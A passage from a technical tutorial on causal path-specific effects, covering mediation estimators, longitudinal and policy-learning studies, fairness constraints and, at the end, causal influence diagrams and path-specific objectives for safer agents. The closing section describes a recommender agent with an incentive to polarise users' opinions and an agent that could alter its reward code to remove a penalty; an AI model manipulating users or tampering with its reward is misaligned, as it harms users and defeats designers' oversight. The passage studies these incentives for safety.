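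Modeling the whole distribution of a continuous mediator such as body weight is hard, but a sequence of regressions avoids it. We fit the outcome model to patients on the drug and use it to predict how each patient not on the drug would fare on it if their mediator kept its observed value. We then regress these predictions on frailty and average the second regression's predictions over everyone in the study.

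A weighting estimator uses the actual outcomes of patients on the drug, but reweights them so that pneumonia is as common as it would be without the drug. Among non-frail patients, 30% get pneumonia with the drug and 10% without it, so each treated non-frail patient with pneumonia counts as a third of a patient, and each one without pneumonia counts as 9/7. With X for frailty and any other measured characteristics, the weight of a treated patient is

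W = 1/P(a | X) × P(M | a′, X)/P(M | a, X)

This requires models of the treatment (who takes the drug) and the mediator, but not of the outcome. Bayes' rule lets us replace the mediator probabilities with treatment probabilities. If the trial is evenly split, a quarter of the non-frail patients with pneumonia are off the drug and three quarters are on it, which gives the same weight of a third. When the mediator is continuous, predicting a yes-or-no treatment from it is easier than modeling its distribution.

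The one-step estimator starts from the plug-in answer and corrects it using the models' prediction errors. Let μ(M, X) be the predicted outcome on the drug, and let η(X) be its average over the mediator values that occur without the drug. The estimate is the average over all patients of

η(X) + [on the drug] × W × (Y − μ(M, X)) + [not on the drug] × 1/P(a′ | X) × (μ(M, X) − η(X))

where each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that the outcome model leaves out frailty. After weighting, it underestimates the survival of non-frail patients by 7.2 percentage points and overestimates that of frail patients by 10.4. The average correction is −1.6 points, which brings 82.6% back to 81%.

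The correction comes from the efficient influence function, which measures how much the target would change if patients with a given record became slightly more common. The variance of this function sets the lowest variance that an estimator can generally reach in large samples without assuming a form for the models.

| Estimator | Models that must be correct |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | Outcome and mediator |
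| Weighting | Treatment and mediator |
| One-step | Any two of treatment, mediator and outcome |

An estimator is multiply robust if it approaches the right answer in large samples when any one of several combinations of its models is correct. In a randomised trial, researchers know the treatment probabilities, so the one-step estimator needs only one of the other two models to be correct.

The one-step estimator also works better with machine-learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as the sample grows. A plug-in estimator passes these errors on directly. The one-step estimator's remaining errors are products of two models' errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.01. Researchers usually fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the corrections on another, so that the models can't fit noise in the patients they are evaluated on.

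All three estimators depend on a correct causal graph. If unmeasured frailty affects both pneumonia and survival, they converge to the same wrong value.

### Positivity and long treatment histories

All three estimators need data on the combinations that appear in the formula, a requirement called positivity. For each set of patient characteristics, some patients must take the drug and others must not, and any mediator value that occurs without the drug must also occur with it. In the worked example with M = A, no patient takes the drug and has M = 0, so we could calculate the natural direct effect of 2 only because we knew the equation for Y.

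Estimates can be unstable even if every combination is possible. If only 2% of patients of a certain kind take the drug, weighting counts each of them as 50 patients, so one unusual outcome can noticeably change the result. A plug-in regression uses no weights, but it extrapolates from other kinds of patient, which makes the problem harder to see.

Repeated treatments make this worse, because a person's weight is inversely proportional to the probability of their whole treatment history. If people have a 50% chance of treatment at every visit, the weight is 16 after four visits and 1,024 after ten. In a study of 2,850 people, fewer than three on average would have any particular ten-visit history. The weights also include a ratio for each mediator whose assigned treatment history differs from the one assigned to the outcome.

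*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, October 2026) extends the one-step estimator to such studies. The method allows any number of mediators and other health measurements between treatments, and assigns each of these variables its own treatment history. It then applies the edge g-formula, so it requires that there is no recanting witness.

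They give two versions. One models the distribution of every variable between treatments. When all of these variables follow either the outcome's treatment history or one alternative history, this version has the same two-out-of-three robustness as before, but with groups of models in place of single models. The other version uses sequential regressions and Bayes' rule. It gives the right answer in large samples if the regressions are correct from the outcome back to some point in the sequence and the models of treatment are correct before that point.

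In simulations with two treatments, Ou and colleagues also tested what happens when the models leave out interactions and other nonlinear terms. With 500 people, about 96% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, but with 8,000 people only 88% did. The bias stayed the same while the intervals narrowed. With Super Learner, which combines several machine-learning methods, coverage was about 92% in the smaller samples and 94% with 8,000 people.

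### Smoking, weight and blood pressure

Ou and colleagues applied the regression-based version to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. They asked how smoking at four examinations affects systolic blood pressure at the last of them, and how much of that effect goes through body mass index (BMI). To define the effect through BMI, they set smoking status to "smoker" along every arrow from smoking to BMI and to "non-smoker" along every other arrow from smoking. This effect includes paths on which BMI goes on to change later cholesterol, but excludes paths on which smoking first changes cholesterol and cholesterol then changes BMI.

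The estimates, in mm Hg with 95% intervals, depend heavily on the choice of models:

| Effect of sustained smoking | Simple regression models | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.65 (−16.53 to 7.22) | 0.13 (−0.91 to 1.16) |
| Through BMI | −1.82 (−3.18 to −0.47) | −0.65 (−1.19 to −0.12) |
| Other routes | −2.83 (−13.96 to 8.30) | 0.78 (−0.14 to 1.70) |

Both sets of models suggest that smoking lowers blood pressure through BMI, but one estimate is nearly three times the other. Neither set shows whether smoking raises or lowers blood pressure overall. The simple models' interval for the total effect is more than eleven times as wide as Super Learner's.

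Positivity is a particular concern here because the models adjust for tobacco use at the start of the study, so they need data on people who began as non-smokers and then smoked at all four later examinations. Probably few of the 1,023 initial non-smokers did so. Analysts often cap extreme weights, accepting some bias for more stable results, but Ou and colleagues did not limit the estimated probabilities.

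The analysis also leaves out people who died or dropped out before the last examination, so the results apply to the 2,850 selected participants, not the original 5,209. Diet and exercise affect both BMI and blood pressure, but the analysis doesn't adjust for them. If the measured variables don't account for diet and exercise, BMI and blood pressure form a recanting district, and the effect through BMI is not identified.

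The same paper includes a sensitivity analysis that shows how the estimate changes if cross-world independence is violated by an assumed amount. Researchers must specify how much average outcomes, under the same fixed treatment and mediator values, differ between people whose own mediator took a given value and people whose mediator did not. The method requires discrete mediators, so researchers would have to divide BMI into categories to use it on the Framingham result.

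### Choosing a treatment by its effect along one path

Doctors can also use these formulas to choose treatments. The usual aim is a policy f that maximises the average outcome E[Y(f(X))], counting every effect of the treatment. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, instead maximise

E[Y(f(X), M(a′))]

The policy chooses the treatment that acts along the direct path to the outcome, while the mediator takes the value it would have under a reference treatment a′. In one example, the treatment A is an HIV drug and the mediator M is adherence, or whether patients take the drug as prescribed. The goal is to find the drugs with the best chemical effect, apart from differences in how easy they are to take.

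Suppose 90% of patients adhere to an easy drug and 50% to a strong one. Adherent patients have an average health score of 70 on the easy drug and 80 on the strong one, and patients who don't adhere score 40 on either. The easy drug gives an average of 67 and the strong drug gives 60, so an ordinary policy chooses the easy drug. With adherence held at 90%, the strong drug would give 76, so the path-specific policy chooses the strong drug. This policy ignores the drug's effect on adherence when comparing drugs but doesn't prevent that effect, so if a doctor follows it and does nothing about adherence, the average will be 60.

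For a single decision, Nabi and colleagues estimate a policy's value with the same weights and one-step correction as above, replacing a with f(X). They then search for the best policy in a simple class. For two decisions, they adapt Q-learning, which finds the best second treatment for each patient history and then the best first treatment, assuming the best second treatment will follow. They weight patients so that adherence at both stages has its reference distribution. The second decision can therefore depend on how well a patient *would have* adhered to the reference drug, whereas a doctor sees how well the patient adhered to the drug they were given.

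The model allows a hidden common cause of patients' health at different times. The health measurements then form a single district, but the policy sets the treatment value for every arrow from treatment into that district, so it is not recanting. A hidden common cause of adherence and health, such as poverty, would make the district recanting.

The data came from more than 50,000 previously untreated patients in a Nigerian HIV programme. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function, and both adherence and drug toxicity had their reference distributions. The table gives the estimated average outcome under each policy, with 95% intervals:

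| Method | Path-specific policy | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, plug-in | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Two decisions, Q-learning | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| One decision, policy search | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| One decision, G-estimation | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

The actual averages were 5.64 for two decisions and 5.54 for one. G-estimation, which models the difference a treatment makes for each kind of patient, favours the ordinary policy, while the other methods favour the path-specific one. The two intervals overlap in every row.

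A higher number in the path-specific column would not show that the policy works better in practice, since that number assumes reference levels of adherence and toxicity. The two-decision results are also hard to believe. An average log count of 5.64 corresponds to a typical count of about 280 cells per cubic millimetre, and 7.34 to about 1,540, which is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500. Choosing differently among the available drugs is unlikely to produce such a large difference within a year.

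The policy search does show that the choice of pathway can change a recommendation. Nabi and colleagues divided the drugs into two groups and searched for the best CD4 threshold below which to prescribe drugs from the first group. The threshold was 550 for the path-specific policy and 250 for the ordinary one, so patients with counts in between would get different drugs under the two policies.

### Edge-specific policies

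The path-specific policy applies a rule to the arrow A → Y and the constant a′ to A → M. An edge-specific policy can apply a different rule to each arrow that leaves the treatment. With a rule f for A → Y and a rule g for A → M, the outcome is Y(f(X), M(g(X))). If g is the doctors' current prescribing rule, for example, adherence stays as it is now while the chemical effect follows the new policy f.

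Nabi and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by Shpitser and Sherman. An ordinary policy is the special case in which every arrow has the same rule, and an edge intervention is the case in which every rule is a constant. To identify the result without hidden common causes, we replace each constant in the edge g-formula with the rule for that arrow:

E[Y(f(X), M(g(X)))] = Σ_{x,m} E[Y | f(x), m, x] P(m | g(x), x) P(x)

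A doctor who writes a single prescription has to use the same rule for every arrow. Using two rules for different arrows requires a treatment with separable parts. Supervised dosing would not be enough to carry out the HIV policy, because it would make everyone adhere, while the policy requires each patient to have the adherence they would have had on the reference drug.

### Several mediators

In June 2026, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, studied policies for a single treatment decision with several mediators, whose causal order may be unknown. They define the effects with randomly drawn mediators, as in the interventional effects of the previous section. Their main assumption, sequential ignorability, has two parts. Among patients with the same measured characteristics X, treatment must be unrelated to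 the potential mediators and outcomes, and Y(a′, m) must be unrelated to M(a) for every pair of treatments. Some targets need more than this:

| Target | Assumption beyond sequential ignorability |
|---|---|
| Total effect | None |
| Direct effect, or effect through all mediators together | None |
| Effect through one mediator, order unknown | This effect does not depend on the reference values of the other mediators |
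| Effects with one mediator held at its reference value while the others respond | The total effect along the remaining paths does not depend on that mediator's reference value |

These extra conditions concern averages among patients with the same X. Dolmatov and colleagues consider the condition in the last row much stronger than the one above it and recommend such targets only when the fixed mediator is weakly related to the others.

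In the HIV example, suppose a drug's toxicity T affects adherence D, and we want to hold adherence at its reference value while toxicity responds to the new drug. The outcome is Y(a, T(a), D(a′)). Because D(a′) depends on T(a′), this outcome involves toxicity under both treatments, so toxicity is a recanting witness. An edge-specific policy avoids this by letting adherence respond to toxicity under the new drug, which gives Y(a, T(a), D(a′, T(a))). This is a different target, and to use it we must know that toxicity comes before adherence.

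Random draws are meant to allow for a recanting witness L. But the paper's formulas use the average outcome given only X, the treatment and the mediators. That average includes an association due to L, so the formulas generally give the wrong interventional effect.

Dolmatov and colleagues also allow for subtracting a cost that depends on the mediators, such as the expense of treating side effects, when evaluating a policy. If each mediator takes the value it has under the chosen treatment, the evaluation accounts for the unwanted pathway without assuming that someone has blocked it.

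They tested the approach on 311,474 kidney transplants to find which recipients could accept a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. The estimated effect on survival through the mediator, rejection of the kidney, was negligible compared with the direct effect, so targeting one pathway would have made little difference. For 31% of patients in the test half of the data, the 95% interval for the total effect included zero, while only 3.63% of patients had received a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. They conclude that more patients could have received one without affecting overall survival, but an interval that includes zero can also include substantial harm.

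## Fair decision rules with forbidden pathways

The HIV policies in the previous section ignored one effect of a drug when comparing treatments. Path-specific effects can also be used to limit how a person's race or sex influences decisions about them. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, use the example of a hotline that receives thousands of calls a year about possible child abuse and neglect. For each call, a screener decides whether to send a caseworker to the family.

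In this section, A stands for the decision and S for the sensitive attribute whose influence we want to limit. For the hotline, the variables are:

- S: the family's race
- X: background characteristics that race does not affect
- M: records that race may affect, such as a history of drug use or prison
- A: whether a caseworker visits
- Y: the result, which combines whether the authorities separate the child from the family and whether the child later needs hospital treatment

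### Permitted and forbidden routes

Nabi and colleagues consider it clearly wrong for race to affect the decision directly (S → A). The route S → M → A may be acceptable if the records help to predict abuse. They also argue that race should not affect whether a child is taken from its family, either directly (S → Y) or through the screener's decision (S → A → Y). They leave the final choice of permitted routes to policymakers, legal experts and the public. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, permitting the route through M lets that difference affect who gets a visit.

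Let s stand for Black families and s′ for white families, the reference group. The two forbidden effects are

Effect on A: E[A(s, M(s′)) − A(s′)]

Effect on Y: E[Y(s, A(s, M(s′)), M(s′)) − Y(s′)]

In both effects, each family has the records it would have had if it were white. If the background terms are independent, the mediation formula identifies them:

Effect on A = Σ_{x,m} (E[A | s, m, x] − E[A | s′, m, x]) p(m | s′, x) p(x)

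Effect on Y = Σ_{x,m} (E[Y | s, m, x] − E[Y | s′, m, x]) p(m | s′, x) p(x)

For example, suppose half the calls concern Black families, half concern white families, and the only record is whether a parent has been in prison:

| | White families | Black families |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a record | 20% | 40% |
| Visits to families without a record | 10% | 20% |
| Visits to families with a record | 50% | 60% |

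Overall, caseworkers visit 18% of white families and 36% of Black families. The forbidden effect on the decision is 10 percentage points, since Black families are 10 points more likely to get a visit whether or not they have a record. The other 8 points come from the difference in records.

### The nearest fair distribution

Nabi and Shpitser proposed in 2018 that fair predictions should come from a "fair world", a distribution in which the forbidden effects are zero or nearly zero and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the data. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

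D(p ‖ q) = Σ_z p(z) log(p(z) / q(z))

Here p is the distribution of the data, q is a candidate replacement, and z runs over all combinations of values of the variables. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows as q gives less probability to cases that are common under p. The fair distribution p* is the q that minimises D(p ‖ q) subject to

ε_j⁻ ≤ g_j(q) ≤ ε_j⁺ for every forbidden effect j

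where g_j(q) is the identifying formula for effect j, calculated from q, and the two values of ε are the tolerated limits. Setting both limits to zero forbids the effect completely.

If there were no records to consider, then in the nearest distribution where race had no effect, caseworkers would visit 27% of each group, halfway between 18% and 36%.

Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average log-likelihood. With a finite sample, analysts fit their models by maximum likelihood but accept only parameters that keep the estimated forbidden effects within the limits. The forbidden effects must be identified, so the method can't handle a choice of pathways that creates a recanting witness unless analysts make further assumptions.

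### From fair predictions to fair policies

A policy trained on past cases can be unfair in two ways. Nabi and colleagues use the term retrospective bias for discrimination already present in the data, such as past decisions that treated families differently because of their race. Prospective bias comes from the new policy, which may use race in ways that maintain old disparities or create new ones.

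Their method has four steps:

1. Fit models of S given X and of M given S and X, choosing parameters that bring weighted estimates of the forbidden effects within the limits. This gives p*(s | x) and p*(m | s, x). The models of A and Y stay unconstrained, because the policymaker will choose a new rule for A and can't control how Y responds to it.
2. Use the past cases to predict the outcome of each action for each combination of background, race and records.
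3. Average these predictions over race and records, using the fair distribution. Alternatively, replace each family's race and records with random draws from that distribution.
4. Choose the policy with the best predicted outcome. The method works with Q-learning, with G-estimation, and with a search through a restricted class of policies, which they call value search.

The third step is necessary because new calls come from the same world as the old data, where race affects records. Nobody knows what record a particular family would have had in the fair world, so the hotline has to consider every record the family might have had, weighted by its probability under p*.

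This prevents the policy from using the family's actual record, which is a serious drawback because the route S → M → A was permitted on the grounds that records help to predict abuse. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses information. They note that constraining more of the models keeps p* closer to the data but leaves more variables to average over.

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, avoid averaging when the task is only to predict an outcome. They train the model on old and new cases together, treating the new cases' outcomes as missing data, so they can use the new cases' actual records. They must retrain the model whenever new cases arrive. They also rewrite the likelihood so that each forbidden effect is one of its parameters, which an analyst can set to zero.

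### What the guarantee covers

Nabi and colleagues claim, in a theorem, that the forbidden effects are zero when the fair models of S and M are combined with any policy and any process that generates outcomes. This cannot be true for every policy. If caseworkers visited every Black family and no white family, race would have a direct effect of 100 percentage points on visits, however common each type of record was.

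The proof relies on E[Y | s, m, x], the average outcome for families of a given race, record and background. This average depends on how often caseworkers visited such families, so it changes with the policy, but the proof uses its value from the old data.

Changing only the models of S and M may not remove the forbidden effect, even under the old policy. In the hotline example, Black families are 10 percentage points more likely to get a visit whatever their record, so the effect is 10 points no matter how common records are. The weighted estimate would still reach zero if the model of S assumed that 61% of calls were about Black families, when the true figure is 50%, but with incorrect weights, it would no longer measure the effect.

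When the policy makes a single decision, the averaging step prevents race from affecting it, because the policy uses neither the family's actual race nor its records. Race can still affect the outcome directly. If a court separates Black children from their families more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a rule for sending caseworkers that ignores race and records cannot reliably correct this. When the policy makes several decisions, race can also affect later ones, because the policy still uses the results of earlier decisions.

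Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, distinguish fairness of actions from fairness of outcomes and study when a policy can achieve both. Suppose a job training programme has these results for people from two groups who are otherwise similar:

| | Find work without training | Find work with training |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 60% |
| Second group | 50% | 80% |

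A policy could give both groups a 60% chance of work by training everyone in the first group and a third of the second. But if both groups had the same chance of training, the second would always do better. A rule that treats both groups the same can equalise their outcomes only if neither group does better both with and without training.

### Results on synthetic and criminal-justice data

Nabi and colleagues first tested their method on 5,000 simulated cases with two decisions each. The forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.918, and they limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1. The forbidden effects on the two decisions were odds ratios of 0.718 and 0.921, which they limited to between 0.95 and 1.05. The average outcome was 4.82 under the existing policy, compared with:

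| Method | Unconstrained policy | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search | 7.62 | 6.27 |

The constrained policies kept about half of the improvement over the existing policy. In a simpler test with one decision, the constraints reduced the improvement by 6% to 19%, depending on the method.

They then used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US courts have used when deciding whether to release people before trial. The data contain no detention decisions suited to the method, so they assumed that courts detained everyone with a score of 7 or more out of 10, which was 28.9% of defendants. Prior convictions were the permitted mediator. They also had to invent a utility, which is 1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 for detaining anyone, and −θ for releasing someone who does reoffend.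 Detention is then better than release when the probability of reoffending is above 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% for θ = 2 and 50% for θ = 3.

For most values of θ, the constrained policy reduced the racial gap in detention compared with the unconstrained one, but did not eliminate it. The two policies differed when θ was between 2 and 3, and both detained fewer people than the assumed existing policy. Above 3, both detained more. The choice of utility could therefore matter as much as the constraint.

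Nabi and colleagues suggest that constraining the route through prior convictions would reduce the gap further. But if the policy averages over race and convictions, it can use only age and gender. Any remaining gap would then come from differences in age and gender between the two groups of defendants.

### Predictions with a closed-form correction

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, constrain the predictions without changing the distribution of the data. Their predictor can use a new person's actual race and records, and the constraint still holds on average if new people come from the same population as the data.

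Let ψ(s, m, x) be the best unconstrained prediction of Y, and code the two groups as S = 1 and S = 0, with 0 as the reference. Suppose the direct effect of S on the prediction is forbidden and the effect through M is permitted. We can write the forbidden effect as Θ = E[D × ψ], where

D(s, m, x) = (2s − 1) / p(s | x) × p(m | S = 0, x) / p(m | s, x)

The prediction with the lowest mean squared error among those with no forbidden effect is

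ψ* = ψ − Θ × D / E[D²]

Multiplying both sides by D and averaging gives Θ − Θ = 0, so the forbidden effect disappears. The mean squared change in the predictions is Θ² / E[D²].

The correction is largest for people with the largest D. These are people whose group is rare among those with the same characteristics, or whose mediator value would be much more common in the reference group. Changing the predictions for these few people removes the average effect with the least loss of accuracy. Nabi and Benkeser warn that some groups therefore receive most of the correction, which may be undesirable even though it is statistically optimal.

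One of their examples has no mediator. X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, people with higher X are more likely to belong to group 1, and the best prediction is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75s. The formula gives:

| X | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after | Effect of S after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.98 | +0.22 |
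| 2 | 0.90 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.50 | −0.52 |

The average effect of S is now zero, but belonging to group 1 raises the prediction for people with middle values of X and lowers it for people with low or high values. The mean squared change in the predictions is 0.100. Nabi and Benkeser compare this with giving everyone the prediction for group 0, for which the mean squared change is 0.28. Predicting from X alone is a better alternative, because it removes the effect of S at every value of X with a mean squared change of only 0.107.

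For probabilities, Nabi and Benkeser derive a similar solution that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Analysts have to estimate Θ and D to apply either version. In simulations with 100 to 1,600 people and an unconstrained effect of about 0.96, predictions made with each of Nabi and Benkeser's four estimators of Θ approached the best possible constrained predictions when every model was correct.

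When the outcome model was wrong, none of the four estimators reached the lowest possible error. The plug-in estimator and a weighting estimator based on the model's own predictions still removed the forbidden effect in large samples. The ordinary weighting estimator did not, and the multiply robust estimator, usually the safest choice, appeared not to either. This is because the correction has to remove the effect of S on the *predictions*, but the last two estimate its effect on the true outcome, which differs when the predictions are wrong.

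### Zero on average and zero for each person

Two families with the same record call the hotline. Under one policy, the first would get a visit only if it were Black, and the second only if it were white. Race determines the decision in both cases, but the direct effects are +1 and −1, so the average effect is zero and the policy satisfies the constraint.

If the families differ in a measured characteristic, such as where they live, analysts can find the problem by requiring a zero effect in each place. Nabi and Benkeser suggest considering constraints of this kind. But suppose the difference depends on which screener answers the phone, and nobody records that. If all the families with this record were Black, half would get a visit, and the same share would get one if they were all white. A randomised experiment would give the same result if the screeners ignored race and tossed a coin.

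We can check the direct effect of race on a computer program's decision by running the program twice for each family, changing only the race in the input and keeping any random numbers the same. This doesn't work for effects through the records, because we would have to know what record each family would have had if its race were different.

### Decisions that change later qualifications

The constraints so far apply to people as they are at the time of a decision, but decisions can change people's later qualifications. A person who gets a loan and repays it has a better credit score the next time they apply. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, call a policy fair in the long term if two groups' qualifications would improve by the same total amount, on average, over many decisions.

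Lear and Zhang, citing earlier work by Hu and colleagues, report that long-term fairness can conflict with a ban on the direct route from S to the decision. Suppose one group starts with lower credit scores, and a bank lends to everyone with a score above 600. The bank ignores group membership, but fewer people in that group get the chance to improve their scores by repaying a loan. To close the gap, the bank might have to lend to members of the group with scores below 600.

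Lear and Zhang divide each group's total gain into three parts by comparing the bank's policy with two hypothetical ones. Under the first, the bank refuses every loan. Under the second, people's qualifications develop as they would under the real policy, but the gain at each step is what they would have gained if refused. Suppose the total gains are:

| | Real policy | Mixed policy | Refuse everyone |
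|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The direct part is the difference between the first two columns, which is 4 for the first group and 6 for the second. The delayed part is the difference between the last two columns, which is 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. The last column is the gain that the bank's lending did not cause. The total gap of 5 between the groups therefore consists of a direct gap of 2, a delayed gap of 1 and a gap of 2 that lending did not cause.

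Lear and Zhang train a lending policy to maximise profit, with a penalty for the gap in total gain. An optional second penalty applies when people from different groups who would benefit equally from a loan have different chances of getting one. In three simulated lending environments, both versions produced smaller gaps than ordinary training and two earlier fairness methods. Profits were fairly competitive without the second penalty and tended to be lower with it. Training changed the direct part of the gap more than the delayed part. Because these are penalties and not strict limits, a somewhat unfair policy can still score best if it makes enough profit.

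### When every stakeholder prefers another policy

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal fairness constraints usually lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer the same alternative. In their main example, a college has a limited number of places, and the alternative policy must keep to the same limit. The decision-makers all want more students to graduate, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from an underrepresented group.

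For path-specific constraints, the theorem considers rules of the form

E[A_Π(s′) | W] = E[A | W]

Here A_Π(s′) is the decision if the applicant's race were s′ along the forbidden paths Π only, and W is some of the information about applicants. The main conditions are:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that large numbers of applicants are not tied.
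- W has finitely many values, and at least two of them occur in every racial group.

Under these conditions, the result holds for almost every distribution of applicants, so exceptions require an exact coincidence. The best policies set a threshold for each racial group and admit applicants above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other. The right choice might satisfy one fairness equation, but the others would then hold only by coincidence.

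The theorem's condition on W excludes constraints that apply only to the population average, including those of Nabi and colleagues. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that policies that satisfy these constraints are typically dominated too, but the theorem as stated does not show this.

They illustrate the result with 100,000 simulated applicants. Race affects educational opportunities (E), which affect academic preparation (M), and both opportunities and preparation affect test scores (T). The college sees only race and test scores. If W contains both and every path from race to admission is forbidden, the college has to admit everyone with the same probability.

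To see why, suppose the applicants with the highest chance of admission are Black applicants with high scores. If they had been white, some would have had high scores and others low ones. Their average chance of admission would have to stay the same, and an average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. White applicants must therefore have this chance at every score. The same comparison for other Black applicants shows that they must have it too. The argument fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, since the college could then use thresholds that differ by that amount.

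Nilforoshan and colleagues report the same lottery when only S → E → T → A is forbidden. But in their equations, the direct arrow from race to admission still carries the applicant's actual race, so the constraint requires a lottery only *within* each group, and the two groups could have different admission rates. E is also a recanting witness here, because it affects test scores both directly and through preparation, so a real college could not determine the effect from experiments alone.

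The theorem assumes decision-makers who care only about graduation and diversity, so someone who believes applicants have a right not to be judged through certain pathways can accept it and still support the constraint. The better policies may also use different thresholds for different races, which the law may forbid. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend including diversity in the utility and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences. Bian and colleagues instead treat unfair actions and unfair outcomes as quantities to balance against the policy's value.

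### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these methods assume that a person's race or sex could have been different while other things stayed the same. Nilforoshan and colleagues note the long-standing objection that there is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person's race, and it is unclear whether changing it would mean changing only the person's appearance or also their parents, neighbourhood and family history. Each version could give a different M(s′), and so a different path-specific effect.

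One response is to study *perceived* race or sex. Researchers can send employers identical applications under different names, or hide a person's appearance from the decision-maker. These experiments give the direct route S → A a clear meaning. For white families who call the hotline, we would ask whether screeners would decide differently if they believed the family was Black. We can use the family's actual records, so we don't have to imagine a different past.

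Changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's schooling, so it can't give the same meaning to S → M → A. In a structural causal model, the function for M defines what the records would have been, but someone still has to specify which change of race that function describes. Some critics also argue that features such as neighbourhood or family history are partly what makes someone a member of a racial group in a particular society. On that view, an arrow from race to these features misdescribes the relationship, and there is no separate effect along it to permit or forbid.

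## Training agents on the part of the return that avoids a protected state

Fairness constraints limit how a person's race or sex can affect a decision. Designers may also want to limit how a decision can earn a reward. The recommender system described earlier, for example, can get clicks by changing users' opinions as well as by showing posts that already interest them. The path-specific HIV policies dealt with a similar problem by valuing each drug as if adherence stayed at its reference level. We can do the same in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards.

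### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of variable: decisions, utilities and everything else. The agent chooses the decisions and tries to maximise the expected sum of the utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides, and the other arrows show direct causes, as before.

Let Y be the agent's total utility and X a variable it might influence. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X alone responds as if the agent had made some other decision a. Write Y(X(a)) for the resulting utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

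E[Y(X(a)) | o] ≠ E[Y | o]

for some decision a and some observation o that can occur. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spell out these conditions. The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect of the decision through X.

For example, suppose a recommender can show a neutral post (A = 0) or a polarising one (A = 1). The polarising post is slightly less appealing, but it polarises the user's opinions O, and polarised users click more:

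O = A

Y = 5 − A + 3O

The best policy is to show the polarising post, which gets 7 clicks. If the user's opinions were instead what they would be after the neutral post, the polarising post would get only 4 clicks. Because the two click counts differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

An incentive to influence opinions does not always lead to manipulation. If the polarising post directly lost 4 clicks instead of 1, it would get 4 in total, and the agent would choose the neutral post, which gets 5. The agent would still have the incentive, because polarised opinions alone would raise the neutral post's clicks to 8, but it could polarise the user only by showing the less appealing post.

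Under an older concept, a variable has value of control if an agent would benefit from being able to set it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if no move could make that happen. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decision can influence that variable. In their main example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance. The lecturer has an incentive on attendance but not on student illness, because the decision can't make students ill or well.

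### A test using only the graph

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The path is necessary because, without it, the two expectations in the definition are equal. If there is no path from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If there is no path from X to a utility, changing X does not change Y.

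For the other half, they show that whenever such a path exists, some choice of functions for the variables creates an incentive. Other functions on the same graph may not. For instance, the path from posts through opinions to clicks makes an incentive possible, but there is none if users click on the same posts whatever their opinions. The test can therefore rule out an incentive using the graph alone, but it can't confirm one.

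The graph must also be causally correct. In the recommender example, opinions always match the post, so we could replace the formula for clicks with Y = 5 + 2A and remove the arrow from opinions to clicks. The new graph would fit the data under every policy, but it would not show the incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues give pairs of graphs with the same problem.

### Delicate state

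An obvious way to prevent manipulation is to penalise it, but this requires designers to say which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose another approach for what they call delicate state. This is a part of the environment that is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They give five reasons why specifying a reward may be hard:

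| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| There may be no acceptable ranking | It may be unethical for a system to steer users towards any particular political view |
| Designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking | A recommender's designers would have to write down which preferences users should have |
| The agent may be able to disable the reward | An agent that alters the code of its reward function can also remove the penalty for altering it |
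| The law may forbid the reward | Deliberately influencing an asset's price may be market manipulation |
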